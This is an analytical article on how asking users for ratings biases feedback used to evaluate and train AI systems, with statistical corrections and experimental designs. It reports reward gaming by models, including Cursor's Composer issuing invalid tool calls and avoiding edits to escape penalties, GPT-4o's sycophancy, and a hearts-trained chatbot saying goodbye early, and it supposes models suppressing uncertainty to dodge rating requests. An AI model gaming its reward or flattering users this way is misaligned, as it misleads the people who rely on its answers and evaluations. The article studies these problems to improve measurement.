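Randomly assigned incentives can also help with the correction. If people offered a larger reward give different answers on average, researchers can use the difference to learn about those who need more persuading to respond. But *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) describes such methods as relying on incentives that change response rates "without affecting the responses themselves". The Norwegian survey seems to have met this condition, since the researchers found no evidence that the incentives changed people's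 answers, and 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits matched official records. However, a survey may well change how satisfied a user feels with a chatbot, whereas it can't change whether someone applied for benefits last month.

### A correction designed for AI feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan developed a method for estimating an AI system's quality from sparse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The method first sorts prompts into topics. Software converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists, and a clustering algorithm groups the prompts whose lists are close together.

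A response model estimates the share of answers in each topic that users rate, and a quality model estimates the share of those ratings that are positive. For topics with few ratings, both models pull the estimates toward the overall pattern, so that three negative ratings don't produce a very low estimate for a topic. The method then averages the topics, weighting each by how often people ask about it. This keeps code from counting too much if users rate answers about code ten times as often as answers about recipes.

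This basic version corrects for differences between topics but not within them. If annoyed programmers rate answers more often than contented ones, the estimate for code will still be too low. For each topic, the company knows how many answers users rated and how many of those ratings were positive. Those two numbers aren't enough to determine three unknowns: the share of good answers, the chance that a user rates a good answer, and the chance that a user rates a bad one.

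The example of 10,000 users shows the problem. Each row of this table would produce exactly 160 positive and 120 negative ratings:

| True satisfaction | Satisfied users who answer | Dissatisfied users who answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 57% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 12.0% |

More data of the same kind would not help, because a million users would fit all four rows equally well. The company needs outside knowledge about who answers. Let *k* be how many times likelier dissatisfied users are to answer than satisfied ones. Then:

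satisfied users / dissatisfied users = *k* × (positive ratings / negative ratings)

If *k* is 3, the ratio is 3 × 160/120 = 4, so satisfaction is 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys in which the ratio of negative to positive feedback ranges from 1.5 to 6. Using that range for *k* gives a satisfaction rate from 67% to 89%.

Their informed version starts by assuming that users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, with considerable leeway around both figures. They tested it with simulated user feedback on a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counting 62.5% of the answers as good. In the main test, the simulated users were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, depending on the topic. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

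| Method | Good and bad answers equally likely to get a rating | Bad answers up to 10 times likelier | Bad answers up to 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 2.5 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 0.2 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Informed version | 12.5 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

The informed version was much more accurate when dissatisfied users were overrepresented, but less accurate than the raw average when they were not. Its estimates were also imprecise. In the main test, the 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, which was too wide to show whether a new model was better than the old one.

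All the ratings in this test were simulated, and the simulation suited the method. Good answers had a 2% to 12% chance of receiving a rating, depending on the topic, and the informed version assumed 7%, the midpoint of that range. About 17% of all answers received a rating, far more than the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers describe as typical. The simulated users always gave the correct verdict, so the test could not show what happens when asking for a rating changes the ratings people give.

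The assumed response rates are hard to obtain in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from a company's dashboard by assuming that about half of the AI's answers are good. In the example, this would mean that 160 of 5,000 satisfied users and 120 of 5,000 dissatisfied users had responded. Putting those rates back into the formula just returns the 50% satisfaction rate assumed at the start. The researchers argue that the procedure isn't circular, since they allow a wide range around the assumed rates, but that makes the estimate less precise without moving its center toward the truth.

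They also say the assumed rates should carry over to new models as long as the feedback buttons stay the same. But in the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, a short message about how the algorithm worked changed how often people used the buttons, even though the buttons stayed the same.

A sample of answers graded by human reviewers is a better source of outside knowledge, and Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend it. Using a language model as the grader is cheaper but riskier. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without a user's feedback. When a problem could be fixed only with the feedback, the language models acting as judges often preferred the answer that still had the problem. A company that calibrated its ratings against such judges could discount justified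 complaints.

### When the request lowers satisfaction

So far, 80% of users in the example have been satisfied whether or not the company asks for a rating. Now suppose that the request interrupts people and lowers satisfaction to 77%, while the response rates stay at 2% and 6%.

| For 10,000 users who see the request | Request has no effect | Request lowers satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied before the request | 8,000 | 8,000 |
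| Satisfied after the request | 8,000 | 7,700 |
| Positive ratings | 160 | 154 |
| Negative ratings | 120 | 138 |
| Raw average | 57% | 53% |
| Average after perfect weighting | 80% | 77% |

Perfect weighting completely removes the effect of selection, but it doesn't remove the effect of asking. Each positive rating still stands for 50 satisfied users and each negative one for 16.7 dissatisfied users, but these users have all just seen a pop-up. In the notation used earlier, with *S* for satisfaction in place of *Y*, weighting recovers the average of *S*(1), but the company wanted the average of *S*(0). The difference is the average exposure effect on satisfaction, here −3 percentage points, and a better model of who answers can't reveal it.

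The same is true if the request changes only what people report. Some satisfied users might give a thumbs-down because they think the company is looking for faults. Weighting would make their answers count for the right number of people, but it would not recover the answers they would otherwise have given.

Selection is by far the larger problem in this example, accounting for 23 points compared with three for the request. The three-point effect is invented, and no experiment has measured the real one for an AI assistant. But a company that corrected for selection would have no warning that the request's effect remained. It would see a lower raw average and slightly more responses (292 instead of 280), which could just as easily mean that the product had become worse.

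Whether 77% is accurate depends on how many users the company asks. If it shows the request to everyone, 77% is the share of users satisfied with the product, pop-up included. If it asks a random 5%, the other 95% are satisfied at the 80% rate, so satisfaction across all users is 79.85% (0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 77), but even perfect weighting still gives 77%. Asking fewer people interrupts fewer users but makes the estimate less accurate for the whole user base.

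## Training models on ratings that the requests have altered

When a company trains a model on users' ratings, the effects of asking for those ratings can change how the model behaves. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, each answer is scored, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The scores can come from users' ratings, often through a reward model. If a pop-up annoys people and they rate an answer lower because of it, training will make the model less likely to write answers like that one.

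None of the companies discussed here has published an estimate of how large this problem is. But their accounts show that a model in training readily learns whatever goes along with a good score, including things that do little to help the user.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. About one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The model's average score for a new version of the chatbot predicted how many hearts users would give that version, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions.

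The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

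Hearts started at one per thousand replies, so a 28% increase means 28 more per 100,000 replies, while the helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

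The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. But the goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if saying "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, using it in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.72% would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone.

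Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to stay, but they did not report whether users of the new versions stayed longer. A chatbot that ends conversations early could receive more hearts but fewer visits.

Users give hearts without being asked, so no request distorted them. But a request tied to the end of a conversation would add to the problem. Quickchat AI's rating request, for example, can appear when the user closes the chat window. If a company trained a model on these ratings, the model could get more good ones by ending the conversation as soon as the user seemed pleased.

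### Thumbs data and the GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was handled, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the thumbs data probably made matters worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term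 satisfaction.

OpenAI described this as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the thumbs data. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the thumbs data contributed to the flattery.

The account is clearer about why testing missed the problem. Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model with a small number of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the product. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained to get that rating will also do well on a test that counts it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. Ratings altered by requests could mislead a company in the same way if it used them both to train a model and to test it, because the distortion would look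 like an improvement.

### Video recommenders trained on questionnaires

Video platforms train directly on answers to rating requests. TikTok places surveys in the stream of videos and asks whether viewers liked a recent video or found it inappropriate. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a model that predicts how a viewer would answer each survey question about a video. The platform uses the predictions to rank videos:

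video's score = Σ *w*ᵢ × (predicted probability of survey answer *i*) + other scores

The other scores include predictions of whether the viewer will press "like" or share the video, and *w*ᵢ is the weight on each survey answer. The researchers used propensity weighting to correct for differences in who answers. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the rate at which survey respondents called videos inappropriate by 2.06%. Viewers report and dislike videos without being asked, so those two results suggest that the system did more than learn to please survey respondents.

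Yu and colleagues describe random survey answers as an unsolved problem. The survey may also encourage inaccurate answers, because viewers who say a video is unsuitable get a second page asking why. Viewers who have learned this can avoid the extra page by calling the video suitable.

Kuaishou updates its recommender continuously as questionnaire answers arrive. Because so few viewers respond, Li and colleagues gave the answers their own part of the neural network, so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and viewing time would not outweigh them. They then trained the main ranking model to match that part's predictions of which videos satisfy people. In a seven-day test, watch time rose by 0.56% in one setting and 0.46% in the other. The measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%.

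TikTok and Kuaishou both compared ranking systems. Neither compared viewers who saw surveys with viewers who didn't, so their results can't show whether asking altered the answers. Kuaishou's recommender also affects who gets asked. People who abandon a video at once never see the question, so they can't answer "Dissatisfied", while people who watch for ten seconds and are then disappointed can. Viewing-time data may reveal the videos that people abandon at once.

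### A coding model updated every five hours

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its model Composer several times a day based on users' behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, checks that it hasn't become worse on a set of tests, and releases it again. The reactions are implicit feedback, such as whether a programmer keeps an edit or sends a dissatisfied message. In a live test, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13%.

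Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a tool call in the right format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task, because a discarded example brought no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

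In both cases, the model gained by influencing whether it received a score. A rating request creates the same opportunity if the model's behavior determines when the request appears.

Some researchers consider the benefits of constant learning too large to give up. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, argues that companies which largely ignore the feedback their systems already receive miss out on better performance indefinitely. Jackson and colleagues add that real users, because they are trying to get something done, expose cheating that a simulated test would reward. That argument is good when the cheating gets in users' way, as broken tool calls do, but weaker when a model learns to avoid triggering rating requests, because most users would be glad to see fewer of them.

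### Asking as an action

For the general problem, let *t* number the user's exchanges with the system. The letters *A*, *R* and *F* still stand for the request, the reply and the rating. Let *Z*ₜ be the user's state, including trust, patience and habits, and let *X*ₜ be the system's answer.

1. The system chooses an answer *X*ₜ and whether to ask for a rating (*A*ₜ = 1) or not (*A*ₜ = 0).
2. The user gets some benefit *B*ₜ from the answer, which the company can't observe.
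3. If *A*ₜ = 1 and the user replies (*R*ₜ = 1), the system sees a rating *F*ₜ.
4. The user moves to a new state *Z*ₜ₊₁, which depends on *Z*ₜ, *X*ₜ, *A*ₜ and *R*ₜ.

The company wants to maximize total benefit over time. Reactivity makes this harder because the request may cause *F*ₜ to differ from *B*ₜ, and because *A*ₜ affects *Z*ₜ₊₁ and therefore how the user judges later answers. Three areas of research cover parts of this problem.

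**Rewards that are costly to observe.** In active reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward for every action but sees it only if it pays a fee. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study the simplest case, a repeated choice among several options with unknown average rewards. The system tries to minimize its expected loss compared with always choosing the best option without asking:

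expected loss = E[Σ (*μ** − reward at step *t* + *c* × *A*ₜ)]

Here *μ** is the average reward of the best option and *c* is the fee. The fee slows learning, so the loss in the hardest cases over *n* steps grows in proportion to *n*^(2/3), compared with *n*^(1/2) when rewards are free to observe. For a million steps, those figures are 10,000 and 1,000, leaving out constants. The best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good, because a system that doesn't ask learns nothing new and has less time left at the next step to benefit from an answer.

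This model assumes that *c* is known and constant, and that each option's rewards don't change over time. Reactivity violates both assumptions. *c* may be small for a user's first pop-up and large for the tenth, and an annoyed user may get less out of the same answer a week later. The argument for stopping also fails, because ratings from March may not be accurate for the same users in June.

A Markov decision process is a standard model of a series of choices where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A monitored Markov decision process adds a second process, the monitor, that determines whether the system observes each reward. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the system can have a dedicated ASK action and can incur a penalty for using the monitor.

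In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it either shows the true reward or hides it. In their example, a human supervisor leaves the room. The system no longer sees any rewards, but the supervisor would still give the same ones "*if present*". They also assume that the environment's next state does not depend on the monitor, though the monitor's next state can depend on the environment.

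Reactivity violates both assumptions. A request can change the rating, so the monitor isn't truthful. A request can also change whether the user comes back, which is part of the environment. The model can represent some of the harm. A company could treat the user's patience as part of the monitor's state and penalize each request more heavily as patience runs out. But the model couldn't represent a user who enjoys the next answer less because of a pop-up.

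Users who never give ratings cause a further difficulty. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that one standard guarantee requires some chance of seeing the reward for every action in every situation. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm uses the lowest possible value for any reward that can never be seen. An assistant trained that way would avoid even good answers if the people who read them never gave ratings.

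**Performative prediction.** Some predictions change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant more interest because it expects a default, which makes a default more likely. They write *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using a model *θ*, and judge the model by its average error on those data:

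performative risk of *θ* = E[error of *θ* on data drawn from *D*(*θ*)]

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower error when each model is tested on the data it produces itself. A stable model may not be optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same kind of data whenever it is used. Reactivity breaks this assumption because users tired of pop-ups may rate a model differently than they did when they were new. The data also depend on the asking policy *π*, which a company can change without changing the model, so a fuller description would be *D*(*θ*, *π*).

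Later work relaxes the assumption about time. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets people's response depend on their current state as well as the model, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that depend on every model used so far. Either could describe fatigue if the asking policy counted as part of the model. Performative reinforcement learning, described in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), may fit best, because it allows the system's entire policy to change both users' behavior and the rewards. But its basic definition does not include a choice about whether to see a reward, so that would have to be added from monitored decision processes.

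### Two equally good models

Suppose a company is choosing between two models whose answers are equally good. Without any requests, 60% of the users of either model would return the next day. The first model triggers a rating request in 30% of sessions and the second in 5%, and each request lowers the chance of returning by two percentage points. The return rates are then:

- First model: 60 − 0.30 × 2 = 59.4%
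- Second model: 60 − 0.05 × 2 = 59.9%

A system that learns from return rates will rank the second model higher, although the two differ only in how often users see a pop-up. It would do so even if the first model's answers were slightly better, as long as the improvement raised that model's return rate by less than half a percentage point.

A large company could easily detect a gap of half a percentage point. With one session per user, it would need about 150,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The two-point loss is hypothetical, and the real effect might be positive, as it was for subscriptions on the freemium website. If each request instead raised the chance of returning by two points, the rates would be 60.6% and 60.1%, and the system would favor the first model, again because of the requests.

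Looking only at sessions without a request doesn't solve the problem. If the first model asks for a rating whenever it is unsure, its sessions without requests will mostly be easy ones, which will inflate its return rate in those sessions.

### Requests that the model can trigger

The first model in the example might ask for ratings more often because it expresses doubt more often. Many systems could reasonably ask for a rating when the model is unsure, because the company learns most from ratings then. But if requests make users less likely to return, a model rewarded when users return can improve its score by sounding confident, since it would then trigger fewer requests.

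Suppose training has this effect, and the first model's request rate drops from 30% to 5%. Its return rate rises to 59.9%, so it appears to have improved. But the company gets about a sixth as many ratings, and most of the lost ratings would have come from sessions where the model used to admit doubt. The next round of training is less likely to correct the model's mistakes in those sessions because there is less evidence of them.

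Training on the ratings themselves can cause a different feedback loop. Users with difficult questions see the most rating requests, and some give lower ratings because of the interruption. Those ratings then change how the model answers difficult questions, even if its old answers were fine. The new kind of answer has few ratings, so the model's uncertainty stays high and the same users keep getting requests.

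Requests triggered by signs of success inflate the share of positive ratings. Suppose 70 of every 100 sessions go well, and the system asks for a rating whenever a user says thank you. If users say it in 40% of good sessions and 10% of bad ones, the system will ask in 28 good sessions and 3 bad ones. Even if everyone answers honestly, about 90% of the ratings will be positive, although only 70% of sessions went well.

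The model could then learn to end with a warm farewell that doubles how often people say thank you in both good and bad sessions. The system would ask for ratings in 56 good sessions and six bad ones. The average rating would stay at 90%, but the number of positive ratings would double. If training rewarded each positive rating, the total reward would also double, even though no user got a better answer.

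These loops can settle into a state that looks healthy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, compares a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. The survey also distinguishes learning, which means fitting the existing data better, from steering, which means changing the data to make them easier to fit. A model that avoids rating requests by sounding confident is steering. Retraining it on the remaining ratings would not reveal the problem, because the ratings that would have revealed it are missing.

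### Ways to reduce the distortion

A company can ask for ratings at random, so that the model's behavior doesn't affect the number of requests. If both models in the example triggered requests in a random 5% of sessions, both would have a return rate of 59.9%, and neither would gain an unfair advantage from the number of requests. Asking would still have its usual effect on the ratings, and the comparison could still be unfair if users found a pop-up more annoying after one model's answers than after the other's.

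The company should also randomize surveys by session, not by question as Kapa does. If one model usually needs five questions to solve a problem and another needs two, Kapa's 4% rule would give users of the first an 18% chance of a survey and users of the second an 8% chance. Some of the first model's lower return rate would be due to its needing more questions, but the extra surveys would exaggerate the difference.

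Random asking wastes some requests on sessions where the company would learn little from a rating. Krueger and colleagues recommend observing a reward only where it could change what the system does. A company could compromise by asking in a random 20% of sessions where the model is unsure and a random 2% of the rest. If the model were unsure more often, users would again get more requests, but many of the sessions where it was unsure would still have none. The company could use those sessions, weighted to account for their known chance of having no request, to estimate how often users would return if requests never interrupted them.

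Users may react to the rule for when ratings are requested as well as to the request itself. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a system to choose its policy at random but assumes that the environment responds only to the policy chosen. But people who know that any session might end with a question may judge every session more critically, including those that end without one.

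**Logging every request.** Ratings alone don't show how often the system asked. A useful log would record every request, including those users ignored, with its trigger, its probability of appearing and the model version. The company could then distinguish requests that users ignored from requests that were never made. Han and colleagues labeled every reply without a heart as a negative example, which was reasonable because any user could have given one. With pop-ups, the same rule would penalize answers the system never asked about. Discarding those answers can also backfire, as Cursor found with broken tool calls.

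But a log can't separate the effect of a request from the effect of whatever triggered it. If the system always asks for a rating when the model is unsure, the company has no comparable sessions without a request. Logging therefore works best when the system decides at random whether to ask in some sessions.

One idea from active reinforcement learning is to penalize the system for each request. This makes sense when the system is deciding whether to ask, since a rating should be worth more than the annoyance it causes, but not when the company is comparing answers. In the example, the first model has already lost 0.6 points because of its requests. A further penalty of two points per request would lower its score to 58.8 and the second model's to 59.8, doubling the unfair gap.

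To compare answers, the company should add the loss back:

corrected return rate = observed return rate + share of sessions with a request × loss per request

This gives 60% for both models, but only if the company knows that the loss per request is two points. If it estimated the loss at one point, the corrected rates would be 59.7% and 59.95%, and half the bias would remain. A penalty can also train a model not to express uncertainty if doing so triggers requests. The company should therefore apply the penalty to the part of the system that decides when to ask, not to the part that writes answers.

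A company can ask for fewer ratings if it learns more from each one. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes agents that receive one piece of user feedback per task. When the agent is idle, it makes practice attempts at the task and scores them with a rubric built from the original attempt and the user's feedback, so the user doesn't have to judge every attempt. But if a badly timed request made the user harsher, the rubric could make the scores for all the practice attempts harsher too.

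### Feedback volunteered in conversation

Users often tell a chatbot what is wrong without being asked. Someone who writes "No, I meant the 2019 figures" has a reason to be specific, because they want a better answer. Developers can also learn from the message what went wrong, which they can't from a thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on such comments improved models on reasoning and other tasks. The researchers used a fixed set of conversations. They expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but they did not test this.

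Liu and colleagues tested whether models improved more from training on the content of users' feedback than from training only on whether it was positive or negative. The content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They concluded that this feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as training data.

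Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare answers regenerated with the user's feedback against answers regenerated from scratch, and the model scored those made from scratch higher. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that the fault lay in this evaluation.

To test whether such automated judgments were reliable, Don-Yehiya and colleagues put deliberate errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, such as by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential step. They asked two models to revise the answers with and without simulated feedback that explained how to fix the error. They repeated the test with 1,000 examples of real feedback.

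| Share of revisions that fixed the problem | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Deliberate errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

When only the larger model's revision with feedback fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision in 54.6% of the cases with deliberate errors and 34% of the cases with real feedback. This is good evidence that an automated judge can underestimate the value of feedback, so the comparison by Liu and colleagues probably understated it.

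Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't show that training on the feedback would produce a better model. They only had models revise individual answers, and a correction that fixes one user's answer may teach a model little about the next user's question. Their results on real feedback are also less certain. They used a language model to judge whether each revision had dealt with the user's complaint, which favors revisions written with that complaint in view, even if the complaint was mistaken. The language model's judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on deliberate errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but much less on real feedback (a kappa of 0.24).

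Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether a revision fixed a particular fault, while Liu and colleagues measured whether feedback improved performance more generally. A company could reasonably use volunteered corrections now to find and repair specific faults. Before relying on them for general training, it should train one model with the corrections and one without, then have people compare the models' answers to new questions without knowing which model produced which.

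Learning from these comments avoids interrupting people, but the sample is still selective because many dissatisfied users leave without explaining why. Some corrections also reflect personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to remove feedback that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question, such as a late request to make a recipe vegan, and kept only 47.9% of the examples. Pop-ups can also reduce the feedback users volunteer, as they may have done on MovieLens, so a company that uses both still needs to record which users it asked.

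A model can also learn to discourage complaints. If training penalizes a chatbot when users send dissatisfied messages, a chatbot that says goodbye early will receive fewer of them, whether or not it solved the problem. Cursor can partly check for this because it also measures whether programmers keep the generated code. An assistant that gives advice about relationships or health has no equally clear record of what happened afterward.

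## Experiments that separate the effect of asking from the effect of the product

To find out whether a new version of its product is better, a company usually runs an A/B test. It randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares what the two groups do. Many companies also compare how the groups rate the product, as Li and colleagues did at Kuaishou. Random assignment means the groups start out alike, but rating requests may affect them differently.

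### When an A/B test with a survey goes wrong

Let *q* be the share of users who see a request, and *e* the average change that a request makes to their later behavior. The comparison between versions is then:

measured difference = true difference + (*q* × *e* in the new version) − (*q* × *e* in the old version)

The true difference is the one the company would find if neither version asked for ratings. Suppose 60% of users would then return to the old version the next day and 61% to the new one. The table shows what the company would measure in three situations.

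| Situation | Users asked (old, new) | Effect of a request in points (old, new) | Measured return rate (old, new) | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking has the same effect in both versions | 20%, 20% | −2, −2 | 59.6%, 60.6% | 1.0 |
| Asking does more harm in the new version | 20%, 20% | −2, −6 | 59.6%, 59.8% | 0.2 |
| The new version triggers more requests | 20%, 60% | −2, −2 | 59.6%, 59.8% | 0.2 |

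When asking lowers the return rate by 0.4 points in both versions, the comparison between them is still accurate. When a request does more harm in the new version, perhaps because the pop-up covers its longer answers, most of the measured improvement disappears. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of asking depends on the version. Most of the measured improvement also disappears when the new version triggers three times as many requests. The last two rows show identical return rates, but the company should redesign the pop-up in the first case and equalize the number of requests in the second.

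An interaction distorts comparisons of ratings more than comparisons of return rates. Only people who see a request can answer it, so *q* is effectively 1 and no unasked users dilute the error. If a request lowered satisfaction by two points in the old version and six in the new, the comparison of ratings would be off by four points, not 0.8.

The frequency of requests can also change the answers. *Effectiveness of SMS messaging for diarrhoea measurement* reports a trial that randomly varied how often people were asked about children's diarrhea. The estimated share of two-week periods with diarrhea was 51.2% with daily questions and 21.9% with fortnightly ones. Asking three questions at a time instead of one made no difference. Daily questions may catch mild episodes that people forget within a fortnight, or they may lead people to count trivial ones. Either way, comparing a group asked daily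 with one asked fortnightly would show a large difference in health that might not exist.

Differences in who answers a survey can bias a comparison between two versions of a product, even if being asked doesn't affect users. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated an A/B test in which both versions satisfied users equally. About 15% of users answered the survey in one version and 9% in the other, and users' satisfaction was related to whether they answered. Comparing the answers without correcting for this showed a false difference of seven percentage points.

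Yildiz and colleagues tried several corrections on 5,000 simulated tests with 10,000 users each. The best one typically missed by 2.9 points with the exact characteristics that drove both satisfaction and response, and by 3.4 points with only distorted versions of them. Another method had almost no bias on average with the exact characteristics, but its estimates varied so much that it typically missed by 6.1 points, and by 10 with the distorted ones. Like the weighting methods described earlier, these corrections assume that recorded facts explain who answers, and they can't remove an effect of asking.

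Sometimes a company can't randomize which version users get. When LinkedIn replaced its mobile app in 2015, app stores controlled the release, so Duan and colleagues compared a survey from before the launch with one from after. Members actively looking for a job were six times as likely to answer as other members (0.96% against 0.16%), and their scores were 22 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100. Adjusting for job-seeking and activity lowered the American score by about six points. Duan and colleagues say they don't know how much bias remained.

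### Surveys that may have hidden the effect of a treatment

The best evidence that asking can distort an experiment comes from development economics, where researchers often interview households before testing a program on them. *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field studies in which researchers randomly chose which households to interview, then measured later behavior without relying on self-reports. In the three health studies, interviews increased the use of water treatment products or the purchase of medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, interviews had no detected effect on borrowing.

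Development Impact's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation* describes a study in the Philippines in which interviewed households were 25% more likely to buy insurance, even when the offer came several months later. The interview had hundreds of questions, at most six of which concerned insurance, and none asked what people intended to do. Zwane and colleagues suggest that the interviews drew attention to needs that households had been neglecting.

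They also found that frequent questions about diarrhea biased the estimated benefit of a cleaner water source. This is an interaction between the interviews and the program, because the interviews changed the program's apparent effect. In an A/B test of an AI assistant, repeated questions about accuracy could similarly teach users of both versions to check answers. A new version that encouraged checking would then appear to add little.

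Treurniet (2021), in *The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology*, looked for the same problem among 2,572 Kenyan farmers. Researchers had interviewed some of them, mostly chosen by lottery, before offering everyone a product that protects maize from a poisonous mold. The interview had up to 158 questions, at most nine of them about the poison. Being interviewed raised the share of farmers who bought the product by 9.2 percentage points. Among the farmers the lottery left out, 12% bought it.

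Half of the farming groups also received an offer of a higher price for safe maize. The offer raised the average purchase by 0.27 kg among farmers who were not interviewed and by a statistically insignificant 0.08 kg among those who were. Treurniet writes in his abstract that the offer's effect disappears among interviewed farmers, but when he tested directly whether the interview changed that effect, the estimate was −0.215 kg with a standard error of the same size. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.21 kg, so the data are consistent with both a large change and no change.

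These studies show that the distortion is possible, but their numbers don't apply to rating requests. A long interview at home is a much bigger event than a pop-up. It can also remind people of a danger they had stopped thinking about, whereas someone using a chatbot already has the product on the screen.

### Crossing the version with the request

A company can measure the interaction directly by randomizing both which version users get and whether they are asked for ratings. This two-by-two experiment derives from a design that the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 for studies where a pretest might change how people respond to training. In the modern Solomon four-group design, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or control condition and, separately, to be measured beforehand or not.

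For a rating request, the steps are:

1. Assign each user at random to the old or the new version.
2. Independently assign each user to receive requests or not.
3. Use the same asking policy in both versions.
4. Record later behavior for everyone, including users who ignore the requests or leave.

Let *M* be the average of *Y*, the later behavior, in each of the four groups. The company can calculate:

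- effect of the version without requests = *M*(new, not asked) − *M*(old, not asked)
- effect of asking in the old version = *M*(old, asked) − *M*(old, not asked)
- interaction = [*M*(new, asked) − *M*(new, not asked)] − [*M*(old, asked) − *M*(old, not asked)]

In the second row of the earlier table, the old version's return rate would be 60% without a request and 58% with one, and the new version's would be 61% and 55%. The interaction is (55 − 61) − (58 − 60), or −4 points. The new version's return rate is one point higher than the old one's when the company asks nobody for a rating, and three points lower when it asks everybody.

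This works for return visits or subscriptions, which a company can observe in all four groups, but not for ratings, because users who never see a request can't answer one. Solomon's design partly solves this problem, since everyone in it takes the final test. A company could send requests to half the users of each version for a month, then ask all users the same question once. A difference between the two halves' answers would reflect the earlier requests. But the final question can have its own effect, which this design can't remove because everyone is asked it.

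### Request times for users who see no request

Products usually show a rating request after some event, such as a user's third session. The control group needs to be measured from the same event, or the comparison will favor the users who saw the request.

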